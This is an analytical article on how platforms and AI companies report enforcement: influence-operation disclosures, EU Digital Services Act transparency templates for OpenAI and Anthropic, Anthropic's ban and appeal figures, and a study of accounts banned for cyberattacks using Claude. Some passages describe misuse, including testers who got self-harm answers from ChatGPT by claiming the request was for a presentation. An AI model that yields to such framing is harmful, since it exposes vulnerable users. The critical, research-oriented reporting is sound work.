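| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | France and seven African countries | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Israel, probably for several paying clients | France, Britain, Iran and five others | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Russia | Armenia and its diaspora | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Russia | Moldova, Ukraine, the US and African countries | 144 | 8,000 | 900 |

The network with the fewest accounts had by far the most Page followers. Follower counts are only a rough guide, because some followers may be fake. The Israeli network ran automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular.

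X's disclosure in the same month caused similar confusion. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that X found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta complains that politicians were already describing this as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers. X had not said how much engagement the 200 received or what the rest were doing.

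Propagandists can benefit from such exaggeration. Before the 2018 midterms, the Internet Research Agency published a manifesto boasting that it controlled American elections, apparently hoping that its exposure would frighten voters.

The companies had some good reasons to hold data back. In its public files, Twitter disguised the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, in case it had included real people or hacked accounts by mistake. Vetted researchers could see the names if they signed an agreement on how they would use the data. Reddit explained in 2018 that it had kept quiet during its investigation to avoid revealing what it knew. A less respectable reason was to avoid criticism. François and douek observe that Facebook and Twitter disclosed the most and drew most of the criticism, while companies that disclosed little were largely left alone.

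### How access ended

Twitter stopped adding to the public archive in early 2022, when it launched the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium and began giving new datasets only to vetted members. It planned for these datasets to cover more kinds of rule-breaking. It opened applications in September and had accepted about 50 researchers by October 27, when Elon Musk bought the company. It had released the midterm data the day before.

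The consortium then stalled because nearly all of its 10 to 15 staff had left by January 2023, as Dang (2023) reports in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law*. Former employees said that at least a dozen datasets had been awaiting release. Twitter never formally told members that the programme had closed. Members could still use the old data then, but Pote and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it was no longer available from the company. X had also removed the app names their study depended on and made its data very expensive for researchers. DiResta adds that politics contributed, because Republican investigators in Congress had begun to treat cooperation between platforms and researchers as censorship.

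Meta still reports on covert influence networks, but less often and with a weaker claim to completeness. It moved from single announcements to monthly reports in 2020 and quarterly ones in 2022. In 2020 it said that the monthly reports covered every network it had removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior. With its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published that December, Meta moved to two reports a year, added sections on scams and AI, and warned that the report was "not meant to reflect the entirety of our security enforcements". Readers can therefore no longer infer from a drop in reported networks that Meta found fewer.

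The two reports in 2026 came out in March and August. Meta still posts indicators of compromise on the code-sharing site GitHub. But according to its transparency site, it shut down CrowdTangle, the basis of its archive for researchers, on August 14, 2024. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, limits what researchers can download more tightly.

### Public posts and private prompts

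Some of the people who developed these methods now work at AI companies. Ben Nimmo helped to expose Spamouflage while leading investigations at Graphika, then joined Facebook in 2021 and OpenAI in 2024. In 2019 François, then at Graphika, proposed analysing disinformation by its actors, behavior and content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) adapts this format, arranging cases under actor, behavior, completions (the model's answers) and impact.

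Anyone can save a public post before a platform deletes it. When X described a Chinese network without releasing the data, Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, was still able to reconstruct part of the network, and he found that it had essentially no audience. Prompts are private, however, so outsiders have no copy unless the AI company releases them.

In one of OpenAI's cases from early 2025, a user with apparent links to China used ChatGPT to generate comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia and Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. OpenAI found the comments on X and the articles on Latin American news sites, where they were often published the day they were written. Readers can look up the articles and their bylines, but they have to trust OpenAI that ChatGPT produced them and that the user wrote prompts in Chinese.

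In the other case, accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to edit sales pitches for a tool that supposedly monitored protests in the West for Chinese security services. The accounts also generated comments that OpenAI could not find online. OpenAI said it could not verify the pitches, and outsiders have even less evidence to check them against.

Prompts can reveal intentions that aren't apparent from posts. One of the same accounts had ChatGPT write what looked like a year-end performance review, which claimed that the account's user had generated phishing emails for clients in China. But an AI company usually can't see how many people read the propaganda, while a social platform can. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network that Meta began investigating after a tip from Google and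 then linked to activity that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported the previous August. This corroboration is useful, but all four companies relied on evidence that the public couldn't see.

Pantè and colleagues' check, which undermined the claim of cooperation between states, would be almost impossible to repeat with prompts. It required posts from ordinary users, and nobody outside an AI company can collect a comparable sample of ordinary conversations. Privacy is also a stronger objection to sharing chatbot conversations than it was to sharing Twitter's archive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, while the ordinary Twitter users had written their posts for the public.

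Meta's August 2026 report contains some evidence that outsiders can check and some that they can't. Its section on influence operations names websites that outsiders can investigate. In the section on Meta AI, the company's chatbot, Meta analyses about a month of prompts that a classifier had flagged as possible hacking, and reports that nearly 92% of them involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). Because that figure covers only flagged prompts, it depends heavily on what Meta built the classifier to look for, and outsiders can't read the prompts to see whether the classifier was right.

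## The EU's standard reporting format, applied to platforms and then to chatbots

Meta and Twitter decided for themselves what to publish about their enforcement, and both later cut back what outsiders could see. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which took full effect on February 17, 2024, requires online services to publish figures on their moderation. Since July 2025, they have had to use a common template. Legislators wrote the law before chatbots became popular, with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI now fill in the same template, but it fits their products badly.

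### Duties that grow with a service's size

Small companies don't have to report, and most other online services publish one report a year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU as Very Large Online Platforms or Very Large Online Search Engines, and these designated services have the heaviest duties. It had designated 28 by the end of August 2026.

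| Duty | Who must comply | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All but small companies | Totals for government orders, user notices, the company's own enforcement, complaints and automated tools, once a year or every six months for the largest services |
| Statements of reasons | Online platforms | An entry in a public database for each moderation decision |
| Independent audit | The largest services | A yearly opinion on whether the service complied with the law |
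| Data access | The largest services | Internal data for vetted researchers, and publicly accessible data for others |

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over transparency faults in its public archive of advertisements and other breaches, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Researcher access has started more slowly. The same article reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for data by the end of 2025, six of which were withdrawn.

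### What companies must fill in

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the template, which has eight sections of figures and one of text. Companies must publish the completed files within two months of the end of the reporting period and keep every version public for at least five years. They may correct a report if they mark the new version clearly. According to Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), the company released its report for the second half of 2025 on February 27, 2026, and a second version on April 1. Anyone quoting a figure from such a report needs to note its version.

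Companies sort their figures by type of violation. The template has 14 main categories of content, from animal welfare to violence, and one more for other breaches of a company's own rules. Two further categories cover orders and notices that don't specify a type. Companies can add subcategories if they describe them, but they can't add main categories.

The list includes phishing and account hijacking under scams and fraud, but it has no entry for malware or breaking into computer networks. An AI company that bans a user for writing ransomware could create a "malware" subcategory under scams and fraud, under risks for public security, or under other breaches of its terms. If one company puts malware under scams and fraud and another doesn't, their fraud totals won't be comparable, even though both followed the instructions.

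In other respects the template requires more than any platform published voluntarily. Companies must report the precision and recall (the detection rate) of their automated systems, with separate rows for each one. In the text section, they must give a measure of how much illegal or forbidden content people encounter, such as its share of all views, which Meta calls prevalence. They must also explain any change in definitions or methods that would have altered earlier figures. Facebook told its academic advisers in 2019 that estimating how much hate speech it missed was not a priority, but EU law now requires, on paper, something close to that estimate.

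The instructions, however, let each company choose how to measure the recall it reports "for automatically removed content". The easiest method is to test a classifier on examples the company has already labelled. If the test set contains 100 violations and the classifier finds 90, the company can report a recall of 90%. But a test set contains only the kinds of violation the company already knows about. The same classifier might find only 5% of violations on the live service if most attackers have learned to phrase their requests differently. The company would have to review a random sample of activity to discover this.

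Reported response times can also make companies look faster than they are. A company must report the median time it took to act on users' notices, but it may exclude notices on which it decided not to act. A company that acts on 100 notices within two hours and takes three weeks to reject another 900 can therefore report a median of two hours or less.

### Millions of decisions a day in a public database

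When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons that explains what it did, on what legal or contractual grounds, and whether software was involved. It must also submit the statement "without undue delay" to the Commission's public database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) explains that this was new because earlier disclosures gave totals for periods of six months or more, which made it hard for outsiders to study individual decisions.

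Platforms can submit the statements automatically, as the European Commission's *API and Schema* page describes, which produces an enormous file whose entries all have the same fields. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) examined all the statements that eight large social networks submitted between September 25 and November 25, 2023, the database's first two months. It left out decisions about content published before August 25, when the DSA's rules began to apply to these networks. For each decision it recorded four main fields: the type of content, whether the platform considered it illegal or only against its own rules, how far the decision was automated, and what the platform did. A researcher can use these fields to compare how readily LinkedIn and TikTok delete material or leave decisions to software. The fields don't include the post itself, so the researcher can't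 judge whether a decision was right.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo and colleagues, 2023) was the broadest check of the data. It analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. It compared the platforms on the restrictions they used, the content they restricted, how quickly they acted and how much they automated. It then compared each platform's statements with its own transparency report.

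A platform's transparency reports and its entries in the database should match, since both describe the same company's moderation. Trujillo and colleagues found widespread inconsistencies, with X's the worst, and concluded that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure. They advised caution in drawing any conclusions about moderation from platforms' self-reported data. The database was only a few months old, so some of the errors may have been start-up problems. Still, someone who read only the transparency reports would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

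The European Commission has since made this kind of check easier. Its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) notes that the template's categories now match the database's, so anyone can look for mismatches at scale. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two accounts is wrong or uses a different definition. A match is only weak evidence that both are accurate, because a company can produce them from the same internal records, and if its reviewers mistake satire for hate speech, both will contain the error.

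### What the auditors found

The largest services must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the DSA, including the duty to report, whereas EY assessed Facebook's figures using Meta's own definitions.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 published audits, 19 of which gave a negative overall opinion. Auditors also give a separate opinion on each obligation, and a service can fail overall even if it passes on nearly all of them. Only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, while 79% were positive without comments.

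The overall opinions are also inconsistent. X received no negative opinion on any single obligation, yet its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into the company. Facebook and Instagram were under investigation too, and their auditors responded by giving no overall opinion at all. The opinions on individual obligations are a better guide, and for transparency they improved between the first and second years of audits:

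| Obligation | Negative opinions, 2023/24 | Negative opinions, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the basic transparency report | 31% | 22% |
| Extra figures from platforms, such as disputes and suspensions | 36% | 24% |
| Sending decisions to the public database | 26% | 14% |
| Extra figures from the largest platforms, such as accuracy by language | 31% | 14% |

Part of the improvement may come from a change in which services were audited, because four had their first audit in the second year. Only 43% of the services received a positive opinion without comments on the basic report.

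The reasons for the criticism are more informative than the percentages. Some services did not break down their figures by type of restriction. Others left out the error rates of their automated tools, or published totals that did not match their internal data. Several could not show a documented or verified method for their calculations. Auditors also found duplicate entries in the public database and decisions missing from it, because companies were monitoring only part of the submission process. Faults like these could produce the kind of mismatch that Trujillo and colleagues saw from outside in 2023, although the audits cover a later period.

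Auditors with access to internal data can catch errors that a careful outsider can only suspect. But the faults that KPMG lists under transparency reporting do not include reviewers labelling content wrongly. The law may therefore leave the labels unchecked, as EY's work for Facebook did.

### Anthropic reports on part of Claude.ai

Anthropic published its first report in the common template in February 2026, covering May to December 2025. OpenAI's covers all of 2025. The numbers are in spreadsheets, and each company adds a short document explaining how to read them. These explanations matter because both companies had to fit a chatbot into a form designed for other services.

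Anthropic's explanatory document doesn't list the features of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, that the report covers, but it shows that web search is included. Anthropic and the outside company that provides its search results block web addresses with illegal or forbidden content, such as child sexual abuse material, and the report includes the blocks that the search company made at Anthropic's direction. The report also covers Anthropic's own detection systems, and Anthropic mentions action against accounts. The template has separate columns for restricting content and closing accounts, so readers can distinguish blocked web pages from banned users, but the total number of measures in a category combines them.

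The filing can't be reconciled with the company's other figures either. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The DSA report starts two months earlier, covers the service as Anthropic provides it in the EU, and leaves out every feature the law doesn't cover. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore wouldn't show how many bans involved, for example, business customers whose software uses Claude directly.

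The template also has no column for refused requests, so it omits harm that a model prevents by refusing. Anthropic describes training Claude to recognize harmful requests, even when users disguise them as fiction or role-play, as a protection in addition to the moderation in the report. If one company's model refuses to write a phishing email, while another company's model writes it and that company then suspends the user, only the second company has a measure to report. A low total could therefore mean little misuse, poor detection or a model that is good at refusing harmful requests.

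### How OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* is the more useful of the two explanations because it states several of the company's counting rules. The report covers EU users of five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search function, the customized chatbots called GPTs, a discussion forum for developers, and the first version of Sora, a video generator. The list doesn't include OpenAI's coding agent or the API that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

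The template has columns for removing, hiding or labelling content and for suspending or closing accounts, but none for warning a user. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of the service. Its first DSA report, covering 2024, describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that the company may close their accounts. If the system warns 1,000 people and OpenAI closes 50 of their accounts, the spreadsheet will show 1,000 suspensions, though nobody lost access temporarily. Under the Commission's instructions, the suspension column is for measures that resulted in a suspension, so OpenAI's choice is hard to defend. The company could have described the warnings in the text section instead. It did disclose its method, so readers can tell that the suspension figure includes warnings.

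OpenAI may also count several actions against one piece of content. Removing a GPT built for fraud and closing its creator's account would count as two measures. This is reasonable because the template is meant to count measures, but the total doesn't show how many users broke the rules or how many violations there were. If 100 users each received two warnings before OpenAI removed something they had made and closed their accounts, OpenAI would report 400 measures, half of them as suspensions.

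The most misleading figures are probably the response times for whole categories, such as the protection of minors. To calculate one, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, ignoring how many notices each subcategory received. Suppose a category has two subcategories. One receives 10,000 notices, with a median response time of 1 hour. The other receives 10 notices, with a median of 99 hours. The median of two numbers lies halfway between them, so OpenAI would report

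(1 + 99) ÷ 2 = 50 hours.

The median for all 10,010 notices would be about 1 hour, so in this example the method makes OpenAI look fifty times slower than it was. It can also make the company look faster. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 notices and a median of 99 hours, and two others have 10 notices each and medians of 1 and 2 hours. The reported figure would be 2 hours, although the median for all 10,020 notices would be about 99 hours. A reader can correct for this only by going back to the subcategories and their numbers of notices.

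A reported time of "0 hours" is less of a problem. According to OpenAI, it means between 1 and 30 minutes.

The division between illegal content and content that breaks OpenAI's rules is also easy to misread. OpenAI explained in its report on 2024 that it first checks content against its own terms, and considers the law only if the content passes that check and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. As a result, everything that OpenAI moderated on its own initiative that year counted as a breach of terms, including any child sexual abuse material. The spreadsheet therefore shows no illegal content found by OpenAI itself, and would do so even if it had found some.

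OpenAI sorts notices by the violation the user alleged, but it may act on a notice because of a different violation. If users report 100 conversations as terrorism and OpenAI finds that 30 of them are fraud, all 100 notices remain under terrorism. The terrorism count would therefore reflect the category users selected, and would be a poor estimate of how much terrorist material there was.

OpenAI also reports that it received no orders from EU governments under the relevant article in 2025. European police may still have asked for users' data, because the company refers readers to a separate set of reports for government requests. The measures OpenAI took without an order or formal notice include both "proactive and reactive enforcement", so counting them doesn't show how much its own systems found first.

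OpenAI's 2024 report gave no error rate in its explanation of automated moderation. It cited a 42% improvement in a new moderation model's "area under precision recall curve" on an internal test. A classifier gives each item a score, and the company acts on items that score above a threshold it has chosen. The area under the curve summarizes the classifier's performance across all possible thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. A 42% improvement could mean that the area rose from 0.3 to 0.43 or from 0.6 to 0.85, and a user could not tell from either figure how often OpenAI is wrong at the threshold it uses. The report predates the compulsory template, which has fields for precision and recall, so a description like this has not been enough since July 2025.

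Outsiders have tested one part of the reporting process. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and collected harmful answers from ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. In some cases, ChatGPT answered only after they added that the request was for a presentation. On September 17, 2025, they sent the 20 worst answers to OpenAI, one at a time, through its web form for EU users. Over the next two weeks they received one reply, which came seven days after the reports and did not identify which report it was answering.

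Twenty reports from one account are a small sample, and the test can't show whether OpenAI reviewed the other 19 without replying. The problem isn't unique to OpenAI, since 43% of the services in KPMG's comparison received a negative opinion on how they notify people of decisions. But OpenAI's own figures may not reveal the missing replies. If OpenAI reviewed the 19 reports and decided to do nothing, the template allows it to leave them out of its median response time.

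### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web.

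OpenAI supplied the user figure that triggered the decision, an average of 159.1 million people a month using ChatGPT's search function in the EU. That puts it between Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a higher figure of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September 2026.

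OpenAI has four months from the notification, until about the beginning of January 2027, to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to public security, elections, minors, health and fundamental rights. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that OpenAI must repeat this every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. That could be often, since AI companies frequently release new models. OpenAI must also undergo yearly audits, give vetted researchers access to data and publish an archive of the advertisements it has begun to show in ChatGPT.

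OpenAI's transparency reports on ChatGPT will become half-yearly and must give the average number of monthly users in each member state. The law requires accuracy rates and moderator numbers by language only from the largest platforms, not from search engines. The first audit report on ChatGPT is unlikely before 2027, since the services that the Commission designated in 2024 had their first audit reports due in 2025. An auditor could then examine how OpenAI calculates its medians and whether it should count warnings as suspensions. So far, nobody outside the company has had to publish an opinion on either.

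It is not yet settled how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe that only some of ChatGPT's users use search and that many conversations never involve the web. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and they argue that the chat function could count as one. They have favoured treating ChatGPT as a search engine since 2023, so they have some stake in a broad reading. But that reading is plausible, because the Commission has said that it may now investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and "any related system".

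The designation could help researchers who study misuse, though probably less than it would on a social network. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, while other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That is very little compared with the millions of public discussions on Reddit, since most ChatGPT conversations are private. Researchers who want to know how often people use ChatGPT for fraud will have to apply for internal data, argue that fraud is a systemic risk of a search engine, and satisfy OpenAI's and the regulator's concerns about privacy and trade secrets. Judging by the eight German applications, this may be slow.

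### Agents beyond the template

The DSA regulates services that carry, store or find information for people. An AI agent that breaks into a network is doing something else, and most of the activity that worries security researchers falls outside the reports or in uncertain territory:

| Activity | Would the companies' 2025 DSA reports count enforcement against it? | Does ChatGPT's designation cover it? |
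|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's search function returns a page with illegal content | Yes | Yes |
| A user in France asks ChatGPT to write phishing emails | Yes, if OpenAI restricts the account | Only if the chat function counts as a related system |
| A user in France turns OpenAI's coding agent on a company's network | Not as a separate service, since OpenAI doesn't list the agent | Unclear, for the same reason |
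| A criminal in France builds an agent on Anthropic's API | No, because the report covers only Claude.ai | No |
| A user in Brazil has ChatGPT help to attack a hospital in Germany | No, because OpenAI counts only users in the EU | Unclear |

The hospital case may be the most surprising. OpenAI bases its EU figures on where the user is, which makes sense for a social network whose users are also the people it might harm. With an agent, the attacker and the victim can be on different continents. The figures would include enforcement against attackers in Europe, whoever their victims were, but not against attackers elsewhere who target Europeans.

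The public database doesn't supply the missing information, because the duty to submit individual decisions applies to online platforms and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. If the GPT directory or the developer forum counts as a platform, OpenAI may have to submit decisions about those, but the duty would not automatically cover its bans of people who misuse the chatbot or an agent. Researchers therefore can't repeat Trujillo and colleagues' comparison for those bans, which matter most here.

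The threshold of 45 million users is also a poor guide to the danger from agents. Anthropic stated, without giving a figure, that its average number of EU users in the six months to October 31, 2025 was "well below" the threshold, so the DSA doesn't require it to undergo yearly audits or give researchers access. A threshold based on audience makes sense for social networks, because a false rumour does more damage when more people can see it. But an attacker with a capable agent needs only one account and no audience. Powerful agents sold to a few hundred thousand programmers could enable more hacking than a chatbot with 100 million casual users, but under the DSA only the chatbot's provider would have to open its figures to an auditor.

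## Anthropic's ban totals and its study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes enforcement figures that no law requires and that aren't limited to the features the EU's rules cover. It updates its total of banned accounts every six months. In June 2026 it also published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking and similar activity. The study is much more detailed than the totals, but it covers fewer than one in 1,700 of the accounts Anthropic banned over the same year.

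### Four half-years of bans

The series starts in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic published the latest figures in July 2026. The last three columns are ratios calculated from the first three.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals ÷ bans | Successful appeals ÷ appeals | Successful appeals ÷ bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
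| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The number of bans fell by more than a third, then doubled, then rose almost eightfold. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day.

Part of the change in the totals may come from what Anthropic counts. When Anthropic published the first total in February 2025, it mentioned only users who violate its Usage Policy, and it kept that wording in August 2025. In January 2026, it added violations of its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which lists the places where people may use Claude. Anthropic didn't say whether it had begun to count more kinds of ban or was describing more fully what it had always counted, so outsiders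 can't safely compare the 690,000 bans of early 2025 with the 1.45 million that followed.

The rules also changed between those two periods. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published that September, reports that companies from China and other restricted places were still reaching Claude, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. Some of the doubling in late 2025 may therefore come from bans on customers who did nothing harmful with Claude but weren't allowed to use it.

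Neither change explains the much larger jump in 2026. Anthropic listed the same four policies beside the totals of 1.45 million and 11.4 million, and the tighter regional rules were already in force for most of the earlier period.

Growth in the number of customers explains some of the rise in bans. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) reports that paid subscriptions had more than doubled that year, according to an analysis of card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The analysis leaves out free users and users outside the United States. Even if Claude's whole user base had doubled, an eightfold rise in bans would mean four times as many bans per user.

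Replacement accounts could explain much more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes businesses that resell access to Claude to AI laboratories in China, which train their own models on its answers. The resellers spread the traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts and open a new account whenever Anthropic closes one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts. If a network of that size lost and replaced every account once a week, it would add 520,000 bans in half a year, equal to three-quarters of Anthropic's total for the first half of 2025.

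The appeal rate is evidence against attributing the whole increase to throwaway accounts. A reseller has little reason to appeal when a new account is cheap, so a flood of such bans should have lowered the rate sharply, but it only fell from 3.6% to 3.5%. Either many of the additional bans affected people who cared about their accounts, or people who break the rules appeal more than one would expect. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans for Chinese readers, provides some support for the second explanation. It describes a guide that a user posted on a Chinese forum in August 2024, which taught people how to write an English appeal to Anthropic, from the subject line to the explanation for unusual logins.

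Revenue is another reason to doubt that the banned accounts are mostly disposable, since an account that Anthropic closes a minute after sign-up brings in almost nothing. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, before Anthropic limited or ended their access. 袁 puts revenue for those months at about $33 billion, which would make the violators' share $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion.

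This percentage is more informative than the ban totals in that it has a denominator. But it is still a share of what Anthropic caught, and the company warned that the estimate may change as it finds activity it missed. It also combines criminals who pay for help with ransomware and programmers in Shanghai who pay for help with a website.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

The table shows that in early 2026 Anthropic reversed 0.37% of all its bans and 10.6% of the bans that people appealed. A customer could take the first figure to mean that mistaken bans are rare, or the second to mean that they are fairly common, but both figures depend on who appeals, so neither is the rate of wrongful bans.

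Suppose a company bans 1,000,000 accounts, receives 35,000 appeals and restores 3,700 accounts, in line with Anthropic's latest percentages. Suppose also that 5,000 of the appeals come from people it banned by mistake. If everyone wrongly banned appealed, the company made 5,000 mistakes, or 0.5% of its bans. If one in four appealed, it made 20,000 mistakes, or 2%. If one in twenty appealed, it made 100,000, or 10%. The company would publish the same figures in all three cases.

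Banned users have several reasons not to appeal. Casual users may find it easier to open a new account or switch to a competitor. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also says users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which is an obstacle for anyone who has lost access to the account's email address.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the ban was a mistake. A well-written appeal may restore an account that Anthropic was right to close. 袁 describes a man who had used Claude from mainland China for more than a year, knowing that Anthropic doesn't serve the country. Anthropic banned him because its system judged that he was under 18. If he had proved his age and won an appeal, the ban would appear in the statistics as a corrected error, even though the company's rules excluded him anyway.

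The rise in successful appeals deserves more attention than their level. Successful appeals increased about 25-fold between the last two periods, while bans increased eightfold. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned people faster. But its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or it may have issued more bans of a kind that users can easily disprove. For example, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists use by under-18s among the grounds for a ban, and an adult can disprove this with a passport. The company has also warned that replies to appeals were taking longer than normal, so some decisions could have moved from one half-year into the next.

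Anthropic could settle most of this by rechecking a random sample of its bans, including those that nobody appealed, to estimate what share were correct.

### What the totals leave out

The most important omission is the reasons for the bans, because many of them may have nothing to do with misuse. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after they proved their identity with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users with Chinese passports lost their accounts while others kept them. If even half of the 11.4 million bans were of this kind, outsiders could learn very little from the total about hacking, fraud or propaganda.

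The next total will be hard to compare with the last one for the same reason. An updated policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 makes eligibility depend on where a user is and who owns the user's company. Anthropic also told investors that in August and September it had expanded its systems for finding violations. Both changes fall within the same half-year, so if bans rise again, readers won't know how much of the increase came from stricter rules, better detection or more misuse. Separate totals for each of the four policies would remove much of the confusion, and Anthropic must already have some record of why it banned an account when it decides an appeal.

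Anthropic doesn't divide the bans between Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, so outsiders worried about agents can't tell how many bans involved the API or Claude Code. It is also unclear whether closing the account of a company with 60 employees counts as one ban or 60.

Ban totals also don't show how many people were banned, because one persistent user can receive dozens of bans. 袁 mentions new accounts that lasted a minute. Anthropic could report how many banned accounts had sent Claude at least, say, ten requests, and how many it had linked to an account it had already closed.

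Finally, Anthropic does not publish the number of active accounts alongside its ban totals, so nobody can calculate bans per thousand users. It also omits the number of warnings and suspensions. If Anthropic began banning people whom it would previously have warned, the rise in bans would look like an increase in misuse.

### How Anthropic chose and scored 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines what hackers do with Claude, which the ban totals don't show. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems found some of the accounts, and the company's investigators found others. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, picked accounts for which they had enough detail to classify what the user had done, so the sample isn't random.

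This choice affects nearly everything in the study because it overrepresents busy users relative to casual ones. A user who spends three weeks building malware with Claude Code leaves a long record of prompts, files and commands, while one who asks for a single phishing email and disappears leaves little to classify. Guru and colleagues report that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code and that the median account used 16 attack techniques. Both figures may be well above those for all the hackers Anthropic banned.

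Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the methods described in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that many security teams use. The catalogue, maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has 14 tactics, which are goals such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection, and lists techniques for achieving each one. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

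| What the user did with Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Tried to avoid detection in any way | 84.4% |
| Developed malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabled or bypassed security software | About 55% |
| Moved from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and comparatively few had Claude help them inside a victim's network. Counting actions instead of accounts makes the gap look even bigger. Lateral movement, which means moving between machines, made up only 0.7% of the observations.

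Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, for how clear the user's intentions were, how skilled the user was and how hard the user tried to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how much the model could help with the requested harm and how risky the product was. The API and Claude Code earn the most because they can automate actions.
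- Impact, up to 30 points, for actual or potential consequences, as judged by investigators and by the company's classifiers.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them, so a zero for one doesn't cancel the others. For example, someone who writes working malware but has no known victim might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. The account would score 60 by addition and zero by multiplication. Addition makes sense if the aim is to tell investigators where to look first. Guru and colleagues point out that it also means the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a rise in scores isn't evidence of a rise in successful attacks.

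Claude grades the user's skill from the prompts and the tools used, and it might mistake long, jargon-filled prompts for expertise. Such errors can't have distorted the results much, because the ranking of the accounts hardly changed when Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order.

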